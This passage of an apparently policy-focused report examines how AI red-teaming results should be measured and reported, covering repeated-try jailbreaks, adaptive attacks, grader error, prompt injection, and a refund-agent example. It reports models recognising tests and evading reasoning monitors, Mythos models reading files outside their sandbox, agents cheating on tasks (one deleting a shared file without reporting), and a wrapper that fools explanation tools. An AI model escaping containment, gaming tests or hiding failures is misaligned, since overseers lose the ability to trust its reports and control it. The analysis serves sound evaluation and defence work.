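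They then reran part of the experiment to measure the effect of the settings. The most familiar is temperature, which controls how random each choice of word is. At almost every setting, a single try succeeded on about 20% of requests, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it also gave a small chance of success to requests that had almost never succeeded before, and 49 tries were often enough for such a request to succeed at least once.

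Sending the same request repeatedly can rival much more elaborate attacks. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that study's 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times to a small Llama 2 model at high temperature, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a report on any attack should include the result of repeating the plain request the same number of times.

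Many of those 160 requests were also not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The Microsoft researchers found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. A model that sensibly answered all ten would have scored as completely unsafe. Differences between categories can also mislead, because the requests about crime may be harder to get answered than those about adult content.

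Safeguards can change the figures just as much. If 10% of attacks on a model succeed and a separate filter catches 95% of the resulting answers, the developer can truthfully report an attack success rate of 10% for the model or 0.5% for the product.

Llama 2 is several generations old, and current models would produce different rates. But the argument applies to any model, because extra tries raise the success rate of any attack that sometimes works.

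### The mathematics of repeated tries

If each of k tries succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Applying this formula to an average can give the wrong answer. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of complying with each prompt on every try. Model B has a 2% chance on half the prompts and no chance on the rest. Both average 1% on a single try.

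| Tries per prompt | Model A: share of prompts that succeed | Model B: share of prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

An attacker's success rate against model B can never exceed 50%, however many tries they make. A reader who knows only the single-try average can't tell the two models apart or predict what a persistent attacker would achieve, so the report has to give results for each prompt. These results also help the developer concentrate on the half of the prompts where model B is weak, on which an attacker who makes 100 tries succeeds 87% of the time.

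When no attack succeeds in n tries, testers can use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper bound on p, the chance that a single try succeeds. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no success in n tries, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 tries without a success, the bound is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

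The rule applies only if the 300 tries are independent and represent the attacks that matter. Trying one prompt 300 times sets a bound for that prompt alone. Ten prompts tried 30 times each are not 300 independent tries, because tries of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where every prompt either always works or never does, the team has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the share of working prompts is 26%.

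Statistical models can handle such cases better than simple averages. In AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI tests, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases the mixed models measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

### Attackers who learn from failure

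A real attacker varies the attack over 300 tries, and may change the wording, the approach or the target after each refusal. The chance of success can therefore rise from one try to the next. When it does, the formula underestimates the danger, and a run of early failures is weak evidence about later tries.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

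The original figures may well have been correct for the attacks tried, but they were poor evidence of safety because those attacks were not adapted to the defence. A standard should therefore require a team to know what defences it faces and to revise its attacks after each failure. The report should describe the effort as well as the outcome, for example "the first success came after 31 hours and 2,400 tries". If nobody succeeds, the report should conclude only that a team of that skill failed with that much effort, because even an exact confidence interval would not apply to a better team.

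### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A grader has to decide which attacks succeeded. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Any of them can miss real successes or count failures as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the rate that the red team can expect to report:

Reported rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

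Here a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of responses correctly for both. If T is 76% and F is 16% for one system, while T is 90% and F is 30% for the other, the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. The report needs to give both error rates for each system and each kind of attack.

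In one reported case, the choice of grader reversed a safety ranking. Researchers tried the same jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based grader, the jailbreak's success rate was 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With a language model as grader, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so Sonnet looked safer.

False alarms matter most when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, T is 90% and F is 2%, the reported rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false. Testers who know T and F can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

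a = (reported rate − F) / (T − F)

But the correction is unreliable at low rates. If the testers believed that F was 2.5%, they would estimate the true rate at 0.4%, less than half its actual value. It is safer for a person to read every response that the grader counts as a success.

Missed successes are harder to find. Suppose a program runs each of the 60 scenarios for the shop's refund agent 100 times, and the grader reports 18 successes in 6,000 attempts. A person can check all 18 in an afternoon. The team then reads 300 of the other transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no missed successes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unread transcripts could still contain one. That is nearly 60 successes, over three times as many as the grader found.

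*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with nine countries and the European Union taking part. It calls on evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. These requirements are sensible, but a minimum sample size would make them easier to verify.

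Human judgement can also be unreliable. Experts may disagree about whether an answer on chemistry helps a student or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 such ambiguous questions, in which models' behaviour differed significantly from experts' assessments of the questions' severity. For such questions, a report should state how often two experts agreed before it gives a model grader's score. Where possible, grading should not depend on judging text. For the refund agent, a program can check whether the attack worked by comparing the payments ledger with the list of refunds that were due, regardless of what the agent wrote.

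### When the model recognises the test

Even with a correct grader and a large sample, red-team results will be wrong if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness means a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it.

Newer models show the same behaviour. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of its samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The November 2026 system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's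 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because testers often look for it in the same written reasoning.

Recognising a test need not change what a model does. But if a model recognised 41% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, a true failure rate of 10% would be measured as 5.9%. The error would be much larger if the model recognised nearly every test without mentioning it.

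Comparing failure rates in samples with and without signs of test awareness is a useful start, but the two groups may differ in other ways. An obviously artificial scenario may also be an easy one. Testers can make a better comparison by running the same scenario in two versions, one more realistic than the other, and reporting both results. For instance, a refund agent might recognise a test because every customer's account dates from the same morning. Testers could give the invented customers several years of plausible orders and see whether the agent makes more mistakes. Researchers can also look for test recognition in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes.

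### What a numeric pass mark shows

A Chinese national standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, sets pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" indicates, but the authorities can use it when they register services able to shape public opinion. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, breach of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, inaccurate content.

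| What the assessor tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number of questions drawn | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by technical means | At least 90% on each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

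The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which cover political content, violence, pornography and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Assessors must update all three banks at least monthly.

The main text of the standard requires the 90% mark, while the refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods. The main text is stricter on refusals than the appendix because it requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, with no allowance for error.

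An assessor can check these rules, and a model can't pass by refusing everything, because it would fail the test of questions it should answer. The 90% mark also applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a developer can't use a filter to hide a weak model.

A model can still pass if 100 of its 1,000 answers contain a listed risk. The pass mark applies to the total, so those failures may all concern the same few subjects. If the question bank has 2,000 questions and only 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and subversion, a model could fail every question on all three and still expect to score 92.5%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 50 questions are too few to support a strict one. Even if a model answers all 50 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%.

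Sampling error also matters near the threshold. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a model that scores 90.5% has not clearly done better than one that scores 89.5%. Scores from different assessors are even harder to compare, because the standard sets the size and coverage of the question banks but does not supply the questions.

Meeting the pass mark is also weak evidence that a model can resist determined attackers. Testers draw questions at random and are not required to rephrase them after a refusal. A model with a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each question would just meet the standard, but someone who asked it the same question ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The mark is best understood as a minimum standard for ordinary use. It can exclude carelessly made products, but developers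 should not present it as evidence that a product withstands attack.

### Existing guidance on reporting

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is the closest American guidance to a standard for reporting test results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary draft is for technical staff who test language models and agents. Its three parts cover choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

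According to Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two sources of random variation. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have given a different score. The draft tells evaluators to analyse this uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

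Results for individual questions would let readers of a red-team report tell model A from model B, and transcripts would let them regrade the answers. But according to Princeton University, the draft treats the number of tries per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In red teaming, the number of tries also changes what the rate means.

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and recommended that evaluators report how results vary between runs. They had run each task five times in a study of 14 models. They also objected that averages treat all failures alike, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. Attack success rates similarly count an attack that steals €5 from the shop as much as one that steals €5,000, so the report should give the largest loss as well as the rate.

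Neither NIST's draft nor the international guide fills the gap for red teaming. NIST concentrates on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes red teaming from its guide. It does usefully recommend that evaluators comparing models always judge outputs by the same criteria, but it allows them to adapt prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. A red team could apply this by giving its attackers the same budget and success criteria for each system and letting them choose different attacks.

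STREAM is a 2025 proposal on what developers should publish about an evaluation, including what it tests, how they carried it out and how the results informed decisions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and included a three-page template. The first version is limited to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, so a red team would also have to report the attackers' access, their effort and the safeguards they faced. The template is its most useful feature for standards writers because an assessor can see at once which fields a developer has left empty.

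### The minimum contents of a usable report

A usable report lets a reader work out what the rate measures, how far to trust it and what the developer did in response. The table uses invented results to show what such a report would need to include for the shop's refund agent.

| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| The system and its settings | Version 4.2 of the agent, at the temperature customers will get, with filters on and a €500 spending cap |
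| The goals and how the team chose them | 60 scenarios from the threat model, 20 for each type of attacker, including runs with no attacker |
| Attempts and the rule for combining them | 100 tries per scenario, which succeeds if any try does |
| Results per attempt and per scenario | 18 of 6,000 attempts (0.3%); 4 of 60 scenarios (6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 16%) |
| Attackers' access and effort | Five people for 40 hours each, free to revise their attacks; first success after 31 hours |
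| The grader and its errors | Ledger check for payments; people read all 18 reported successes and 300 other transcripts |
| Signs of test recognition | In 7% of transcripts; results given separately for a more realistic version |
| Severity | Largest single loss €480; no customer data disclosed |
| Gaps and changes to the plan | No test of tampered training data; two scenarios replaced after the first day, with reasons |
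| The decision rule, with its date | Signed before the first attack |

The 95% interval is valid only for scenarios like the 60 the team wrote, so the report should keep the results of these repeated trials separate from those of any open-ended searching.

The team should also store the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough. Publishing everything would give criminals working attacks, so the developer can give the assessor the full record and publish only a version without the attack texts.

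The shop could make it a rule not to release the agent while any attack that needs only a customer's account still results in a payment. After a fix, a program would repeat the old attack 300 times, and people who know how the fix works would spend 20 hours trying to get round it. If all 300 repeats fail, the old attack's chance of success is probably below 1%. But if it were 1%, a customer who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of being paid at least once. The shop should therefore also limit how many refund requests an account can make, and the report should give the limit that applied during the test.

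## How developers' red teaming differs

Developers decide for themselves what to attack, who attacks it and how much of the result to publish. VentureBeat compared what four developers published in spring 2026 on prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions that made the shop's agent pay out €5,000, and found that no two disclosures matched.

| Developer | What it published on prompt injection | Success rate before safeguards |
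|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Results for four settings in which agents work, in a 244-page document | 31.5% for an agent in a web browser |
| OpenAI | Results for one setting, connectors, which link a model to outside services | No comparable figure |
| Google | Material in a separate safety framework instead of the model card | No comparable figure |
| Meta | No card for its closed model | No comparable figure |

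VentureBeat treats the 31.5% as the only solid figure in the comparison, though a careless buyer would conclude from these disclosures that Anthropic's agent was the easiest to hijack. If reporting is optional, the developer that reports most can look worst. A standard that calls for such a rate should therefore call for it from everyone selling the same kind of product, and should also call for the rate with safeguards on.

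### Testers, access and hours

Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them explains that outside evaluators may receive a copy with harmlessness training, a copy without it, or both. The card states which configuration Anthropic used for each test, so readers can tell whether a result describes the model's underlying abilities or the product the public gets.

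The outside testing found at least one fault, when a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but still published it.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organisations tested the model before its release in November 2026: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own. But outside testers don't always get the model that the public gets. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a more capable version is a cautious way to check for dangerous abilities, but it would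 be a poor way to judge the safeguards on the finished product.

Developers also measure effort in different ways. OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Claude Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes this testing as a mix of internal red teaming and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. OpenAI's total covers several campaigns against different risks, so readers cannot tell from the two numbers which company tested its safeguards harder.

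Fable 5 also shows that a clean red-teaming result can guarantee little. Soon after its release, somebody found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt American export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July Anthropic had brought the model back with a new request-screening program, or classifier, that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

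Anthropic's original statement may have been accurate, since a jailbreak can be serious without being universal. But even for universal jailbreaks, the rule of three allows a rate as high as one every 333 hours, and a thousand equally skilled attackers would put in 333 hours of work in 20 minutes.

### What result would have stopped a release

System cards often leave out how bad a result would have had to be to change the developer's decision. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran expert trials to measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps with difficult scientific work. These trials are not attacks on the model, but they inform the same release decision. There were two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. Thirteen participants in the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 in the one on rare earths said they could not have finished in time without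 the model.

Those are participants' own estimates of what they could have done alone, and people may be bad at judging that. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of its next threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. He asked the same question about the cybersecurity results. An assessor would have to ask it too, because a developer that sets no limit beforehand can describe almost any result as acceptable afterwards.

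### What an index can measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers. In the July 2025 edition, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with bioterrorism. The other four were Meta, xAI and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. No company received an overall grade above C+. The index also criticised the leading companies for usually leaving out of their reports the reasoning that connected a test to the risk it was supposed to measure.

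Such scores soon go out of date. Within about two months, xAI had published a model card for Grok 4, and DeepSeek had published safety tests, including jailbreaks, with a paper in *Nature*. An index based on published documents also gives the same mark to a company that tests thoroughly in private and one that does no testing. It shows who reports what and can embarrass companies into reporting more, but a buyer who wants to know which model is safer needs other evidence.

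### Red teaming inside companies

Microsoft has published one of the fullest accounts of red teaming as everyday work. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) reports that the company's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Only about a quarter of the products were models, and most were applications, features, plug-ins and "copilots" (assistants built into other software).

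This mix affects what the team finds. In one video-processing application, testers found an outdated software component that an attacker could exploit with a specially made file to reach Microsoft's internal systems. Testing through a chat window probably would not have revealed the fault, because it was unrelated to the model's answers. In another case, a model that accepted text and pictures was much easier to jailbreak when testers put the harmful instructions inside a picture. Neither attack required advanced mathematics, and Microsoft's team concluded that simple methods often work and that real attackers tend to prefer them.

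The account gives lessons and case studies rather than statistics, so readers can't tell from it how often the team succeeded or how Microsoft compares with anyone else. It is also a company's description of its own staff, who are unlikely to criticize their managers in it.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They concluded that organisations get in the way of good testing through "organizational resistance, organizational inertia, and organizational mediocracy". The consequences included companies marginalising some of their red teamers and paying too little attention to users. Subtle risks to vulnerable people often went unnoticed until after a product's release.

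The interviewees' backgrounds may partly explain this. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, their average age was 26, and only two were women. A team like this may be skilled at jailbreaks but not think of how a chatbot could harm a confused 80-year-old or a frightened teenager. The researchers recommend that developers study users and carry out red teaming throughout development, instead of waiting until just before launch.

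The study is too small to show how common these problems are. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and then through one another. Of those whose employers they list, only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, and five were university researchers. But the study does identify problems that standards could easily overlook, since novices whom nobody listens to could meet a requirement for 200 hours of testing.

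### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the safeguards would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two were trained to reason at length before answering.

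OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and also made more things up. Which behaviour is better depends on the use. A model that often declines to answer might suit a hospital better than a novelist.

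Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. It judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

Developers train their models to fix the faults that their own tests reveal, so each company's tests probably favour its own models. This makes Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 more convincing than the same verdict from OpenAI would have been. An unfavourable verdict on the other company's models is harder to interpret, because the fault may be serious or just one that the other company did not test for. Neither company presented the exercise as an exact ranking, partly because each knew its own models far better than the other's.

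The exercise tested each company's models with questions that its own staff had not written. It also required two competitors to agree on access and publication, and either could refuse at any time. A standard can't depend on that goodwill. An outside body that runs the same tests on everyone's models avoids this problem.

### One protocol for every developer

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks but keeps the individual test items private so that they do not end up in training data. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly.

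*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios of this kind, set in 11 environments, and repeated each variant five times.

| Gray Swan test | What the rate measures | Lowest rate cited | Highest rate cited |
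|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | How often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia), 94.3% |
| Public competition, November 2026 | Successes per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI), 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia), 11.4% |

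Cheating rates vary widely, even within one company. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% and the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. A developer's reputation, or its score on last year's model, is therefore a poor guide to how often its current model cheats.

Small differences in the table mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, may be partly due to chance. Twenty-five scenarios are enough to distinguish a model at 4% from one at 63%, but not to rank the models in the middle.

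A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Google makes both the model that scored worst on cheating and the two that scored best on resisting prompt injection, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Prompt injection succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. An agent that never cheats may still obey a stranger's hidden instructions, help someone make a poison or quietly do poor work. For the refund agent, the prompt-injection result matters more than the headline figure for cheating.

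iAfrica adds that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's on prompt injection, where the best two had rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Anthropic's own browser test, half a year earlier, had produced 31.5%. The models, attackers, settings and safeguards were different, so neither figure is wrong. But a customer who compared Anthropic's figure with Google's result from Gray Swan would greatly overestimate the difference between the companies. Only a shared protocol can remove that kind of error.

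Even shared protocols can produce different rankings. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, runs its own test of cheating, CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek each scored 75%, and Grok scored 78%. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must have scored 39% or higher, yet OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test.

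The two organisations may have tested different versions, and they set different tasks. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. A standard that limits cheating would therefore have to specify both the tasks and the instructions. It should probably also require more than one set of tasks, so that developers can't tune a model to a single set.

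Whoever runs a shared test needs to be independent of the developers being tested. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private tests to AI developers. It has also worked with Nvidia on benchmarks, though Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which is slight evidence against favouritism. A standard could go further than a written policy and require the organisation to disclose how much of its income comes from the companies it scores.

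### Competitions

Gray Swan also runs public competitions that pay people for successful attacks and involve far more human effort than a single developer's team could provide. In one in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attackers broke every model at least once in each of four categories, such as leaking confidential data or taking a forbidden action. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. The article also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must be an average over something other than single attacks.

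The competition also showed that a method that broke one of the most secure models often broke other companies' models too. One prompt worked on three Gemini models between 45% and 58% of the time. Developers who test only their own models in private can't observe how attacks transfer between companies. They have a practical reason to share successful attacks with competitors, since a criminal who has broken one company's agent may need to change very little to break another's.

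In a later competition, attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the contest, along with the British and American government institutes. NIST considers such competitions a unique way to assess how secure systems are under attack.

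Requiring attackers to hide their success is realistic, but many ordinary tests don't do it. If the shop's agent pays a thief and then tells the manager about an unusual refund, the shop may recover the money, whereas the thief can repeat the theft every day if the agent reports that all is well.

Red-teaming competitions can also miss faults. Participants look for the faults that win prizes, so they may ignore a dull but costly one in how an agent files invoices. They normally attack a model in an invented setting, without a particular company's data, staff and spending limits. A developer can start with the winning attacks but still has to test its own product.

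### Is red teaming "security theatre"?

Security theatre means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether AI red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". One of their criticisms, as Ren and colleagues summarise it, was that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards undermines red teaming. They wanted organisations to define the aim of each exercise, base it on a realistic threat model and commit to following up the results.

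Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most exercises are too narrow and come too late. Armies invented red teams to challenge a plan before acting on it, but AI companies usually attack a model they have already built. The three researchers would start when a product is conceived, by asking whether it needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until it is retired. In the shop's case, an early red team might have asked why the agent needed the power to pay refunds when it could have prepared them for a person to approve. That question could have prevented the €5,000 loss with less work than 200 hours of attacks.

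They also argue that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the faults, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems. Companies have some incentive to skip this follow-up. Publishing a fault can damage a product's reputation, while announcing that experts attacked it for 1,000 hours is good publicity whatever they found.

Defenders reply that red teams find faults other tests miss, and the evidence supports them. Microsoft's testers found the outdated video component, Anthropic's partner saw the model read files outside its sandbox, and the competitors broke every model they attacked. A fixed list of questions probably would not have produced any of these results, because each depended on someone, or in one case a model, doing something the designers had not expected.

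The criticism that red teaming is theatre is much stronger when red teaming is used as proof of safety. Gray Swan reports that only 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers in its competitions broke anything. A developer that hired only from the other 3,329 could have honestly reported that its experts found no faults. The Fable 5 jailbreak came after testers who were presumably more skilled than those 3,329 had found no faults.

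Red teaming is worth requiring. A successful attack is strong evidence of a fault, but a standard should treat a lack of successful attacks as only weak evidence of safety. To discourage testing done only for show, the standard could require a log that gives, for each fault, the developer's decision, the date of any fix and the result of a retest. It should also require the developer to record beforehand which results would delay the release. An assessor could then check whether testing had led to any fixes or delays, and a developer would find it hard to defend a log of 40 serious faults that led to neither.

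Improvement can be difficult to verify even with a good log. Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of the drop may come from a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August had already listed, among the limits of its analysis, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. More attacks of the same kind would not settle whether the improvement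 is real, which is one reason Anthropic also examines what happens inside its models.

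## What guidance on interpretability could require

Examining a model's internals might show whether it behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. But existing standards contain little guidance on how to produce or check such evidence. They mostly concern the explanations people receive, and a developer can comply with nearly all of them without looking inside the model.

### What existing documents ask for

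*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, proposes that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs ("explanation"). Its audience should be able to understand those reasons ("meaningful"), which should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough of its answer ("knowledge limits").

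Only explanation accuracy directly concerns a model's internals. If the bank attributes its decision to a short credit history when the applicant's postcode determined it, the explanation is clear but inaccurate. Phillips and colleagues describe one way to test accuracy, which is to change the factor named in the explanation and see whether the output changes.

This test needs no access to the model's internals, but developers can cheat on similar tests. LIME, a common tool, explains a decision by making small changes to the input and observing how the output changes. Researchers have built a wrapper that recognises these artificial inputs and returns unbiased results for them, while the system still discriminates against real applicants. Phillips and colleagues noted that measures of explanation accuracy were still under development.

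The international document is ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). It uses "explainability" to cover both explainability and interpretability. It describes methods ranging from error analysis to models simple enough for a person to read, and gives guidance on when each applies.

In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC distinguished a "rationale", which identifies what affected a decision, from a "justification", which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund because the customer writes poor English, but cites the missing receipt. The missing receipt would be a justification even if it played no part in the refusal. A safety standard would have to require the rationale, since a deceptive model could supply good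 justifications indefinitely.

*Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires developers to document the system's purpose in terms a layperson can understand, the source and intended use of its data, and who is liable for correcting errors. The documentation must also list the events the system logs, and designers must publish the accuracy they expect. An assessor can check all of these requirements. ETSI also describes technical methods for explaining a model's decisions, but does not require any of them.

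IEEE 7001-2021 comes closest to requiring something about a system's internals. It sets five levels of transparency for each stakeholder group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the draft with robots. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" For accident investigators, level 4 is a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions, which requires access to its internal processes.

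A conventional robot program can log the rule it applied, but a neural network has no such rule, so its log might contain only the reasons the model wrote down, which may not be the real ones. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks posed a problem and that some of the higher levels needed techniques that did not yet exist. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough.

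| Document | Main audience for the information | What it asks about internals |
|---|---|---|
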